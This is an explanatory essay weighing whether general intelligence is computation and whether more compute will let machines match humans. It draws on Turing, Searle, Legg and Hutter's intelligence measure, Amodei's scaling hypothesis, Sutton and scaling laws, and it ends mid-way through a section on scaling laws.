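# Intelligence as computation, and the claim that more compute closes the gap between humans and machines

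## What is being claimed, and by whom

Many philosophers and AI developers hold that general intelligence, the ability to cope with many kinds of problem, is a kind of computation. On this view, a brain or a computer chip can be intelligent if it carries out the right calculations. Many people in the AI industry also predict that machines will match humans once developers give them enough computing power. Some critics think nobody can obtain a mathematical model of a human mind good enough to run on a computer. Others agree that the mind computes but think the industry is building the wrong kind of learner. Some moral philosophers also object that certain choices, such as between two good careers, have no best answer for a calculation to find.

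The idea that thinking might be mechanical is older than the computer. Philosophy Now's review *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* lists Leibniz, Hobbes and Descartes among the philosophers who considered it. The name "artificial intelligence" caught on after a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. *Philosophy of AI* recounts that the project's organisers worked from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it.

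### Three separate claims

People often argue about three claims as though they were one.

The *computational view* is the claim that general intelligence consists in carrying out the right computations, whatever physical material carries them out. This is a stronger claim than that a computer might one day think. The article *Artificial Intelligence* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "strong AI", the thesis that some artificial computation is thought, from "computationalism", the thesis that all thought is computation. The computational view also goes beyond physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Masley, in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*, cites a figure of 52% for professional philosophers who accept or lean towards physicalism, and argues from physicalism that the brain is "just a very complex machine". That conclusion depends heavily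 on Masley's definition of a machine as any physical system that processes information, follows rules and produces outputs from inputs. The 52% figure does not measure support for the computational view, because a physicalist can reject that view. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe themselves as strict materialists but deny that a computer could reproduce the mind, because they think nobody can obtain the model it would have to run.

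The *scaling hypothesis* is the claim that known learning methods will reach human-level ability if developers supply enough data, training and compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a prominent defender of the hypothesis, says in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he has held a version of it since 2017.

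The *optimisation view of choice* is the claim that choosing well means finding the option that scores highest on some measure of value. People more often assume this than state it. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026), a proposal for building an artificial mind, comes close to stating it when it reduces intelligence to optimisation over many parameters and describes the task of intelligence as finding optimal solutions. Economics has a much older version. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) describes the classical perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, a quantity explained below.

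Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the next. Even if intelligence is computation, a machine might not be able to learn the right computation from data, because some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. The standard example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a message by fixed rules that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Guerzhoy (2024) uses this example in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* when criticizing a claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence from data is infeasible. Guerzhoy argues that the proof establishes only that every learning method fails on some body of data. Nobody has shown whether records of human behaviour are data of that sort.

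Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, argues that the right code is all it takes to create intelligence. Yet he told Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that he had not believed, in his gut, that much bigger auto-complete systems would start to solve word problems. Like most of his colleagues, he expected intelligence to need "an extra something in the code", which he thought would itself be code. The large language models of the early 2020s surprised him, and he changed his mind about how far prediction alone could go.

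Suppose the scaling hypothesis is also true and one day yields a machine that knows everything. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who holds Oxford's chair of jurisprudence, says in Boag's interview *Making hard choices* (2026) that even an all-knowing god or AI would find some choices hard. Her example is a person choosing between life as a lumberjack and life as a journalist. Even a god who knew every detail of both lives would find that neither is better and that they are not equally good. On Chang's account, missing facts are not what makes the choice hard, so it would stay hard even if more compute supplied them all.

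The optimisation view does not depend on the computational view. A believer in immaterial souls can hold that the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility, because that claim is about how options compare and leaves open what kind of thing chooses. Someone can also expect scaling to produce machines that match humans at every task while denying that those machines think. Philosophers use "weak AI" for the view that machines can behave intelligently, whether or not they really think.

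### Two unofficial labels

Critics sometimes use "naive rationalist" for someone who takes all reasoning, including reasoning about what to do, to be calculation. The label combines the computational view with the optimisation view of choice. "Silicon Valley view" refers to the industry's belief that more compute supplies whatever machines still lack, which is the popular form of the scaling hypothesis. Both labels are descriptive. They are not an established pair of terms, and the people they describe do not use them for themselves.

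The labels "rationalist" and "Silicon Valley view" can both mislead. In philosophy, rationalists such as Descartes and Leibniz give reason priority over the senses as a source of knowledge. Today's language models start from random numbers and learn everything from data, which puts them closer to the opposing tradition, empiricism. "Silicon Valley view" suggests more agreement than there is, and a cruder thesis than its better defenders hold. Amodei, for example, lists seven things that matter, and raw compute is only one of them.

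### How the systems work

An *algorithm* is a procedure with steps so exact that a machine can follow them without judgement. Every computer program is an algorithm, including programs that learn.

Most current AI systems are *neural networks*, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by connection strengths, adds them up and passes on a result. The connection strengths and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's *parameters*. Programmers set these through training rather than by hand.

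Training needs an *objective function*, the number that it pushes up or down. The commonest is average error. For each of n examples, a program compares the network's output f(x) with the correct answer y, scores the mismatch with a loss ℓ, and takes the mean:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make this number smaller, and repeats this a very large number of times. *Compute* is the amount of arithmetic this takes, which developers count in individual operations. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute.

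Language models go through at least two stages of training. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece, with its prediction error as the objective function. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right, or from people's ratings of its answers.

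A *utility function* also assigns numbers, but to outcomes, according to how good they are or how much an agent prefers them. An agent that is unsure what will happen can multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results to get the *expected utility*. A job with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 40% chance of one worth 5 has an expected utility of 8, so it beats a job certain to yield 7. A utility function is easy to confuse with an objective function, which is part of the training process rather than a theory of how an agent chooses. Even if training lowered the value of an objective function, the finished system does not necessarily rank all its options by a utility function.

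A *benchmark* is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Landgrebe and Smith describe a static benchmark as a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score alone cannot show how a system will perform when conditions change. That caution is sound even if one rejects their larger argument.

### Three meanings of "the gap"

When someone says that compute will close the gap between humans and machines, the sentence can mean at least three things.

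The gap usually means a difference in performance on tasks. Amodei, for example, describes models that have gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to doctoral and professional work. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that humans differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools that "the level of a human" picks out no particular level. It adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, because their skills fit the narrow range of tasks set by their surroundings and culture. It concludes that "human-level" is "a sociological comparison" and cannot define anything. This is a persuasive point about definitions, but it is weaker against a comparison that specifies the people and the tasks, such as one between a program and professional programmers on a stated set of repairs.

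The phrase can also refer to efficiency of learning. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) emphasizes that people learn from a few examples and apply the lesson to new situations, while language models need vast amounts of data to reach human-level performance on individual tasks. Amodei agrees that models pre-train on trillions of words or pieces of words, more than any human sees. He calls this a genuine puzzle but guesses that it probably does not matter. Whether he is right depends on what one wants from the machine. The number of training examples matters little to a customer who needs working software, but it matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know whether the machine learns as people do.

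Chang describes a different gap, in the capacity to choose and commit. In *Human in the Loop!*, she defines hard choices as those between options that are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She argues that a person can commit to one of these options and by that act of will give themselves a new reason for it. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an account of a talk Chang gave in February 2025, she holds that machines can never replicate this. A machine might predict which option a person would commit to, but the person would still not have committed. If she is right, even a perfect score on every benchmark would not narrow this gap. That also makes her claim difficult to test, since it concerns the nature of the chooser rather than the accuracy of the choices.

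### What researchers assume about intelligence

Some of the disagreement over scaling comes from assumptions about what intelligence is, which few researchers state. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) place AI researchers on a spectrum from "realists" to "pluralists". Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that every intelligent system has to some degree. Pluralists think it is a collection of different capacities, each tied to a kind of creature and its surroundings, with no common scale.

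Their clearest specimen of realism is a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007 for the universal intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over environments μ. V is how well the agent does in an environment, and w is how much that environment counts. Using the formula means assuming that success in different environments can be measured on one scale and added. Pluralists reject that assumption. One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This works superbly on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks serve better. A realist can reply that ants and humans are solving the same problem, how to plan a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that it is the same problem only in the analyst's description.

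Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

Their main evidence that the assumption matters is that researchers interpret the same scaling laws in opposite ways. Realists see smooth improvement across many tasks as convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists think developers are getting better at the tests they chose. The two papers they use to illustrate this are not ideal. The realist example is a 2023 paper in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues called OpenAI's model GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of a general intelligence. The pluralist example is a paper by Melanie Mitchell, who borrowed a joke about the first monkey to climb a tree claiming progress towards the moon. But Mitchell was writing in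 2021, before GPT-4, about earlier excitement over systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. A better example is a later dispute over abilities such as arithmetic, which some researchers saw appear suddenly as models grew. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that pass-or-fail scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Even so, a realist could accept that correction, because steady progress is also consistent with realism.

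Oldenburg and colleagues infer researchers' assumptions from their methods and published interpretations, so their study provides terms for these views but not an estimate of how many people hold each one. The terms help distinguish the computational view from realism. Agüera y Arcas, for example, accepts the computational view but told Crockett that a one-dimensional measure of intelligence makes little sense to him. Chang objected in the New Statesman (2021) that AI treats values as quantities like length or weight, when "there is no meterstick of human values". Pluralists make much the same complaint about intelligence.

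Few of the leading figures take a position on all three claims. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is the hardest to place. Amodei says his hypothesis is basically the same as the one in Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". But Patel, who has interviewed Sutton, paraphrases Sutton's objection to language models as "we're scaling the wrong thing", while cautioning that Sutton might not put it that way.

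| | Computational view | Scaling hypothesis | Optimisation view of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Assumes that computation is enough for human-level performance; takes no stand on what intelligence is | Accepts | Takes no stand |
| Sutton | Accepts, in that he treats learning as an algorithm | Rejects for language models, in Patel's paraphrase | Leans towards it, since reinforcement learning treats a goal as reward to maximise |
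| Landgrebe and Smith | Reject | Reject | Take no stand |
| Chang | Takes no stand on intelligence as a whole; denies that machines can commit | Takes no stand on task performance; denies that more data and compute must align machines with human values | Rejects |

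## The case that intelligence is a kind of computation

The computational view began as a claim about reasoning and grew into a claim about everything the brain does. Thomas Hobbes made the narrower claim in 1651 in *Of Reason and Science*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, where he described reason as "reckoning", meaning adding and subtracting. In his account, a reasoner adds two names to make a statement and two statements to make a syllogism, and a lawyer adds laws to facts to find out who is in the wrong. Hobbes treated prudence, which people pick up from experience, as separate from reckoning, and thought it served them better than bad reasoning did. He also thought that even the ablest people make mistakes in reckoning, so two people who disagree have to accept a judge or come to blows.

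Leibniz hoped that calculation could settle disputes without a judge. In *The True Method* (probably 1677), he pointed out that nobody checks that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105 by laying out 365 piles of stones. People work with the symbols instead, and catch mistakes with a quick test on the digits. He argued that if law, medicine and metaphysics had symbols as exact as those of arithmetic, two people who disagreed could pick up pen and ink and say "Let us calculate, sir". MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, quotes the better-known wording of 1685, in which the parties calculate "to see who is right". Leibniz always added that calculation can yield only what follows from the information given or, where the facts run short, what is most probable.

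Nobody ever built Leibniz's language, but the idea that a person can reason by handling symbols according to rules lasted, and Alan Turing made it precise.

### The Church-Turing thesis

In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations for a living. Turing's paper of that year, reprinted in part in Epstein and Carnielli's *Turing and Post on Computability* (1989), breaks the clerk's work into the smallest steps he could find. The clerk writes symbols in squares on a strip of paper. There can be only finitely many kinds of symbol, because with infinitely many some would look almost identical. The clerk can take in only a few squares at a glance, which is why most people have to count to see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The clerk also has only finitely many states of mind. At each step, the symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what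 the clerk does next. The clerk changes at most one symbol or moves to a nearby square, and may also enter a new state of mind.

Turing removed the need for a "state of mind", which sounds like something no machine could have, by imagining a clerk who does one step at a sitting and then leaves a note explaining how to go on. The note replaces the state of mind, and a machine can follow such notes. We now call this kind of device a Turing machine. Turing also stated, in a sentence that *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces, that one *universal* machine can compute whatever any other Turing machine can, given only a description of that machine.

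The *Church-Turing thesis*, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a person can calculate a function by rote, with pen, paper and unlimited patience, exactly when some Turing machine can compute it. (A function here is any pairing of inputs with outputs.) Nobody can prove the thesis, because "by rote" is an informal idea. Fox (2024) recalls in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Turing placed it "between a theorem and a definition". The best evidence for the thesis is that different accounts of calculability agree. Turing proved that his definition and Church's, which used quite different terms, pick out the same functions. Emil Post independently arrived at an analysis very similar to Turing's in the same year.

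The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that recent writers on the mind often misunderstand the thesis, usually by taking it to imply that the brain computes. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines the best-known arguments from the thesis to that conclusion and rejects them all. The thesis is about what clerks can do by following rules, and it leaves open whether the brain works that way. A defender of the computational view also needs a claim about nature to get from Turing machines to brains.

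### The argument from physics

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch conjectured that a universal computer can simulate every physical process, a claim known as *Deutsch's principle*. Fox uses the name "physical Church-Turing thesis" for a closely related claim, that a physical system can compute a function by following the laws of physics if and only if a Turing machine can compute it. Discoveries in physics could refute this thesis, though they could not change what a clerk can compute by rote. In *Quantized*, Nielsen suggests that physicists might even prove Deutsch's principle from the laws of physics if they required simulation to any desired accuracy instead of the perfect simulation Deutsch asked for.

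With that principle in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The brain is a physical system, and whatever it contributes to intelligent behaviour it contributes through physical processes.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical system as closely as anyone likes.
3. So a computer can simulate a brain, including the way that signals going in lead to signals coming out.
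4. In intellectual work, getting the right signals out is all there is to doing the task.
5. So a computer could do any intellectual work that a brain can do.

A believer in souls will reject the claim that the brain works only through physical processes. Fox answers with a passage in which Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett argue that if a non-physical event ever made a physical difference, we would decide that we had discovered a new kind of physical event. This answer saves physicalism by broadening "physical" to include whatever we discover, but a new kind of physical event might be one that no computer can simulate. The argument then depends on the claim about simulation.

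The evidence for Deutsch's principle is good but incomplete. As far as anyone knows, every physical system obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though sometimes extremely slowly. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) adds that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics to any accuracy, including the laws of chaotic systems. But physicists still have no complete theory that joins quantum mechanics to gravity, so the principle remains a conjecture.

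Chaos raises a different problem. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considers the objection that a small error about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next, so a simulation of a particular brain would soon drift away from the original. He replies with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. No digital computer could predict exactly which approximation to π the analyser would type. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the computer from the analyser. Similarly, the simulation only has to behave like *a* person, without matching a particular person impulse by impulse. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody can obtain even that sort of model, an objection that needs its own section.

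The claim about signals distinguishes intelligence from digestion. A computer simulation of a stomach does not digest any food, but a simulation of a mathematician finding a proof produces a real proof that other mathematicians can use. Anyone who takes intelligence to be an ability to solve problems should therefore find the argument strong. But it does not establish that human brains work by computing, which Piccinini treats as an empirical hypothesis.

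The argument also doesn't imply that people think by following rules, as Hobbes and Leibniz supposed they do when they reason well. Turing considered the objection that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation. Someone might have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, for example, and still not know what to do if both came on together. He agreed that nobody could write a complete set of such rules. But he distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person knows and obeys, from "laws of behaviour", which describe how a person's body behaves whether or not anyone knows them, and a machine needs only the laws. Today's neural networks fit this description well, since nobody writes a rule for each situation they meet.

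### Changing the material

A thought experiment about replacing neurons leads to a similar conclusion. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, gave the best-known version in the 1990s. A surgeon replaces one neuron in a person's brain with a chip that responds to every incoming signal just as the neuron would have. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals that the original neuron would have sent, so the person behaves as before. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one. Someone who could do algebra at the start can still do it at the end, when chips have replaced all their neurons.

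Chalmers himself was interested in consciousness. He found it hard to believe that a person whose experience faded during the operation would go on sincerely describing the bright colours in front of them, and be badly wrong, when nothing had damaged their reasoning. Some people today go further and look for consciousness in machines that never had neurons. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) proposes, as a hypothesis to investigate, that consciousness is a "substrate-free functional property" of certain computational systems. The argument about ability does not depend on who is right about experience.

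The thought experiment works only if the chip can do everything a real neuron does, including responding to hormones, growing new connections and changing with use. If a neuron did something no computer could simulate, a computing chip would fail at the first replacement. So a defender still needs Deutsch's principle, but only to show that a computer can simulate a single cell rather than a whole brain.

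The argument from *multiple realisability* starts from the fact that different materials can do the same job. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used it in the 1960s against the idea that pain simply is a certain state of the human brain, since an octopus, whose nervous system is very unlike ours, might also feel pain. Turing had already made the point about computers. Charles Babbage had designed a computer out of wheels in the nineteenth century. Since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, Turing concluded that electricity "cannot be of theoretical importance", although people attached importance to its use in both brains and modern computers.

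This argument supports only part of the computational view. It establishes that intelligence need not belong to one material, but not that what the materials have in common is a computation. Flight is also multiply realisable, since wings can be made of feathers or aluminium, yet flying is not computing. The claim about computation needs separate support, such as the argument from physics or an account of what intelligence does.

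### Intelligence as prediction and achieving goals

Legg and Hutter's formula for an agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the most exact account of that kind. It starts from an informal definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and in full it reads:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the *agent*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
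- μ is an *environment*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any such history. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
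- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count for most.

Suppose there were just three environments. One rewards the agent for pressing the left button, another for alternating between two buttons, and the third is chess. The table compares a computer that can only play chess, a simple learner that remembers which actions were rewarded, and a better learner that also remembers its previous action. All the numbers are made up, and real environments would need much longer programs.

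| Environment | K | Weight | Chess computer | Simple learner | Learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternate | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Υ | | | 0.001 | 0.288 | 0.338 |

The simple learner's total, for instance, is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/8, or about 0.288. The chess computer comes last despite its perfect play. Legg and Hutter want this result, and they describe Deep Blue as too narrow to score well.

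The weights are there because an agent has to predict without knowing for certain which environment it is in, and many guesses fit what it has seen so far. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits those four numbers and produces 58 next. People prefer 10 because they follow Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. An agent that guesses this way will tend to score well because simple environments carry more weight.

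V is an *expected* reward because how well an agent does may not reflect how intelligent it is. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying "yes" earns the player each of the first twelve notes, but saying it to the thirteenth will get the player shot. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern might say "no" to the thirteenth and survive, but we would not call that choice intelligent.

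No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through strings of digits in order and print the first one that no program under a million bits can produce. But the short program would then have produced that string, which is a contradiction. In practice, a researcher who finds a short program for an environment can never be sure that there is no shorter one. Legg and Hutter instead propose testing agents on a large sample of environments, using a measure of complexity that also counts running time, which makes it computable.

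The agent with the highest possible Υ, which Hutter calls AIXI, considers every environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI either, because it requires K. By this measure, perfect intelligence is not computable, so supporters of the computational view can claim only that machines and people approximate it.

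The weights also depend on the programming language used to define K, a problem that approximation does not solve. In a language where "chess" was a one-bit command, chess would have a weight of 1/2, and the chess computer would go from last place to first with a score of 0.5. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be small if the language is simple, but admit that nobody has found an elegant way to choose it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor altogether. The measure also scores agents by how much reward they collect, which brings in something close to the optimisation view of choice.

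Agüera y Arcas gives a less formal defence in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, which explains both intelligence and life in terms of prediction. In its tenth chapter, which appears online as Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he argues that AI became general as soon as developers trained language models to predict text and let people talk to them. Earlier systems did one task each, whereas a language model can attempt any task someone can describe to it, including tasks nobody had in mind during training. He compares this with the arrival of ENIAC, an early general-purpose computer, in 1945. He thinks the change in kind had already happened by then, although computers have since become enormously faster, and he expects AI to follow the same pattern.

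Agüera y Arcas goes further and suggests that even a narrow task can require general abilities. A powerful enough program for reading handwriting, trained on enough handwritten philosophy, would have to learn some philosophy to guess the illegible words. This helps show how a system that only predicts could learn to do so much else. But he calls a model general if it can attempt any task, and accepts that it may do worse than people at some of them, so a model that is general in his sense may still not match humans.

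### The lookup table

Some critics have argued that no computer, however powerful, could match a human mind. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose based their version on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They argued that a computer that reasons by fixed rules can never establish that its own rules are consistent, while human mathematicians can. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) lists some standard replies. One is that if we allow people occasional mistakes, we should allow computers the same, and then the theorem no longer applies. Another is that mathematicians have also been wrong about which systems are consistent, as the logician Gottlob Frege was about his own.

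Aaronson's more basic objection uses an imaginary table that lists every possible conversation up to some fixed length, say 10^20 bits, and, beside each, what a particular person would say next. People decide that someone has a mind after a fairly short exchange, so it is safe to assume that they would never need a longer conversation than that. Within that limit, a computer that looked up its replies in the table would talk exactly as that person would. The table is finite, so a Turing machine could use it, and so no theorem about what Turing machines can compute could rule out a computer passing as human in conversation.

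The lookup table would be impossibly large. An exchange of 500 bits, about sixty characters of plain text, could go in 2^500 ways, or roughly 3 × 10^150. Aaronson cites an estimate that no observable process could involve more than about 10^122 bits. A table could also handle any finite task, so we learn almost nothing about a task from knowing that a computer could do it in this sense. A critic who thinks machines can never pass such a test has to argue that any program able to pass it would be impossibly large or slow, or impossibly hard to write. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for that, and saw little hope of proving it.

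The philosopher Ned Block, who described such a machine in 1981, thought that the table plainly would not be intelligent, and concluded that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent. Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent if it performed well enough, however absurd its method. Someone who holds the computational view can still agree with Block, because that view requires the right computations. They can say that intelligence lies in producing good answers with limited resources, which the table does not do.

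### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Chinese room* (1980) is the most famous argument against the view. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass Chinese questions under the door. He matches the shapes against the rulebook, copies out other shapes and passes them back, and the people outside read them as fluent answers. The man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Since a computer running a program does only what he does, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

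The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Others proposed giving the program cameras and limbs to connect its symbols with the things they stand for, but Searle replied that a camera would just send in more symbols.

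Aaronson reports another reply. Critics say that the story misleads people into picturing something as crude as a lookup table. They argue that a program small and fast enough to exist would need ways to represent concepts, learn and reason, much as a mind does. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but hesitates to accept it, because it would mean that a program's efficiency is what makes it understand.

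Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, and he grants for the sake of argument that the program converses perfectly. He is consistent in separating the two, and according to Aaronson would say that a best friend who turned out to have a microchip instead of a brain had never been a person. If general intelligence is a matter of ability, the Chinese room does not refute the computational view. The argument is a more serious objection for those who think intelligence requires understanding. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance, their measure already counts it, and if it doesn't, it is irrelevant to the machines they want to build.

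A related objection, which Aaronson traces to Putnam and Searle, is that everything computes everything, so it means nothing to say that brains compute. A waterfall passes through a vast number of states, and with a suitable code someone could match those states to the steps of any program, even one that plays chess. The reply is again about how much computation is needed. To read good chess moves off a waterfall, the person would first need a code that matched each state to the right move, and working out that code would take as much effort as playing the game.

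### Three grades of "computable"

These arguments support claims of very different strength. A task is *computable in principle* if some Turing machine could do it with unlimited time and memory. The lookup table shows that human conversation of any fixed length is computable in this sense. If Deutsch's principle is true, everything else a brain does is too.

A task is *computable with feasible resources* if a machine that could be built would finish it in a reasonable time. Computer scientists usually ask how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, which for a thousand digits is a million. Searching every string of n binary digits takes 2^n steps, which for a thousand digits is about 10^301, too many for any computer to finish. The main evidence that intelligence is feasible is the brain, which has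 about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections between them. It cannot be relying on a lookup table too large to fit in the universe. But the brain may use processes that need few resources in living tissue and are slow to simulate. In 1950 Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage, roughly 125 megabytes, to pass for human in a typed conversation, though he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

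A task is *learnable from data* if someone can find a workable program for it from examples in a reasonable time. Hash functions show that a task may not be learnable even when a small, fast program for it exists. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program for human conversation might exist and yet be too hard for anyone ever to find. Turing had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

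Turing nevertheless thought that learning was the way to build an intelligent machine. He estimated that sixty programmers could write the necessary instructions by hand in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded, and remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He proposed programming something like a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then educating it. Children show that this can work from at least one starting point, because they reach adult intelligence after a limited amount of experience. But they start with brains shaped by evolution and learn by acting on the world and watching what happens, so their success is weaker evidence that the method would work for a network that starts from random numbers and learns mostly from text.

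## The case that more compute closes the gap

Turing hoped a machine could learn what sixty programmers would need fifty years to write. Defenders of the scaling hypothesis think researchers have already found learning methods good enough for the job, and that today's systems fall short of human-level ability mostly because they lack scale. In their view, more compute helps by letting a simple learning method absorb more data and find better solutions, but size alone would not make a computer intelligent without such a method and some other ingredients.

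### Where the hypothesis came from

Amodei wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, and told Patel in February 2026 that he had seen very little since then that conflicts with it. The document was not specifically about language models. OpenAI's first GPT model had only just appeared, and other researchers were using reinforcement learning to train systems to play games such as Go and Dota. Some people treated reasoning as a separate problem that would need methods of its own. Amodei's claim was that clever new techniques matter very little beside seven other things:

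1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective function that "can scale to the moon"
6. normalisation
7. conditioning

An objective function scales, in Amodei's sense, if a system can keep improving at it more or less indefinitely. He counts both prediction error and reward as examples. The last two items keep the numbers inside a network stable, so that a very large training run doesn't break down.

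Amodei illustrates why breadth matters with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at fiction did not help it much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the internet and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen.

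A list this long also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If an enormous training run produced a disappointing model, a defender could always blame the data or the objective function.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reached much the same view from the history of AI. In chess, most researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program relying on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with a program that combined search with learning from games against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held researchers back, because computation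 kept getting cheaper and general methods could use more of it. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

This is good evidence against relying on hand-built knowledge, but weaker evidence for any particular learning method, and Sutton himself later criticised language models. He also acknowledges that the winning vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which makes a network look for the same pattern everywhere in an image.

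The pseudonymous writer Gwern applied the idea to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a long essay on OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, yet when shown a few examples of a task, such as unscrambling anagrams, it would attempt new ones. Gwern calls this "meta-learning", or learning to learn, and stresses that nobody had designed GPT-3 to do it.

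The essay distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. The weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind, and each part will then need a great deal of compute. Someone who holds the weak version would buy just as much compute but still expect decades of invention. Amodei's position is close to the strong version.

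### Scaling laws

Besides citing history, defenders can predict how much a larger training run will help. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss on each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of zero.

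Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their average loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
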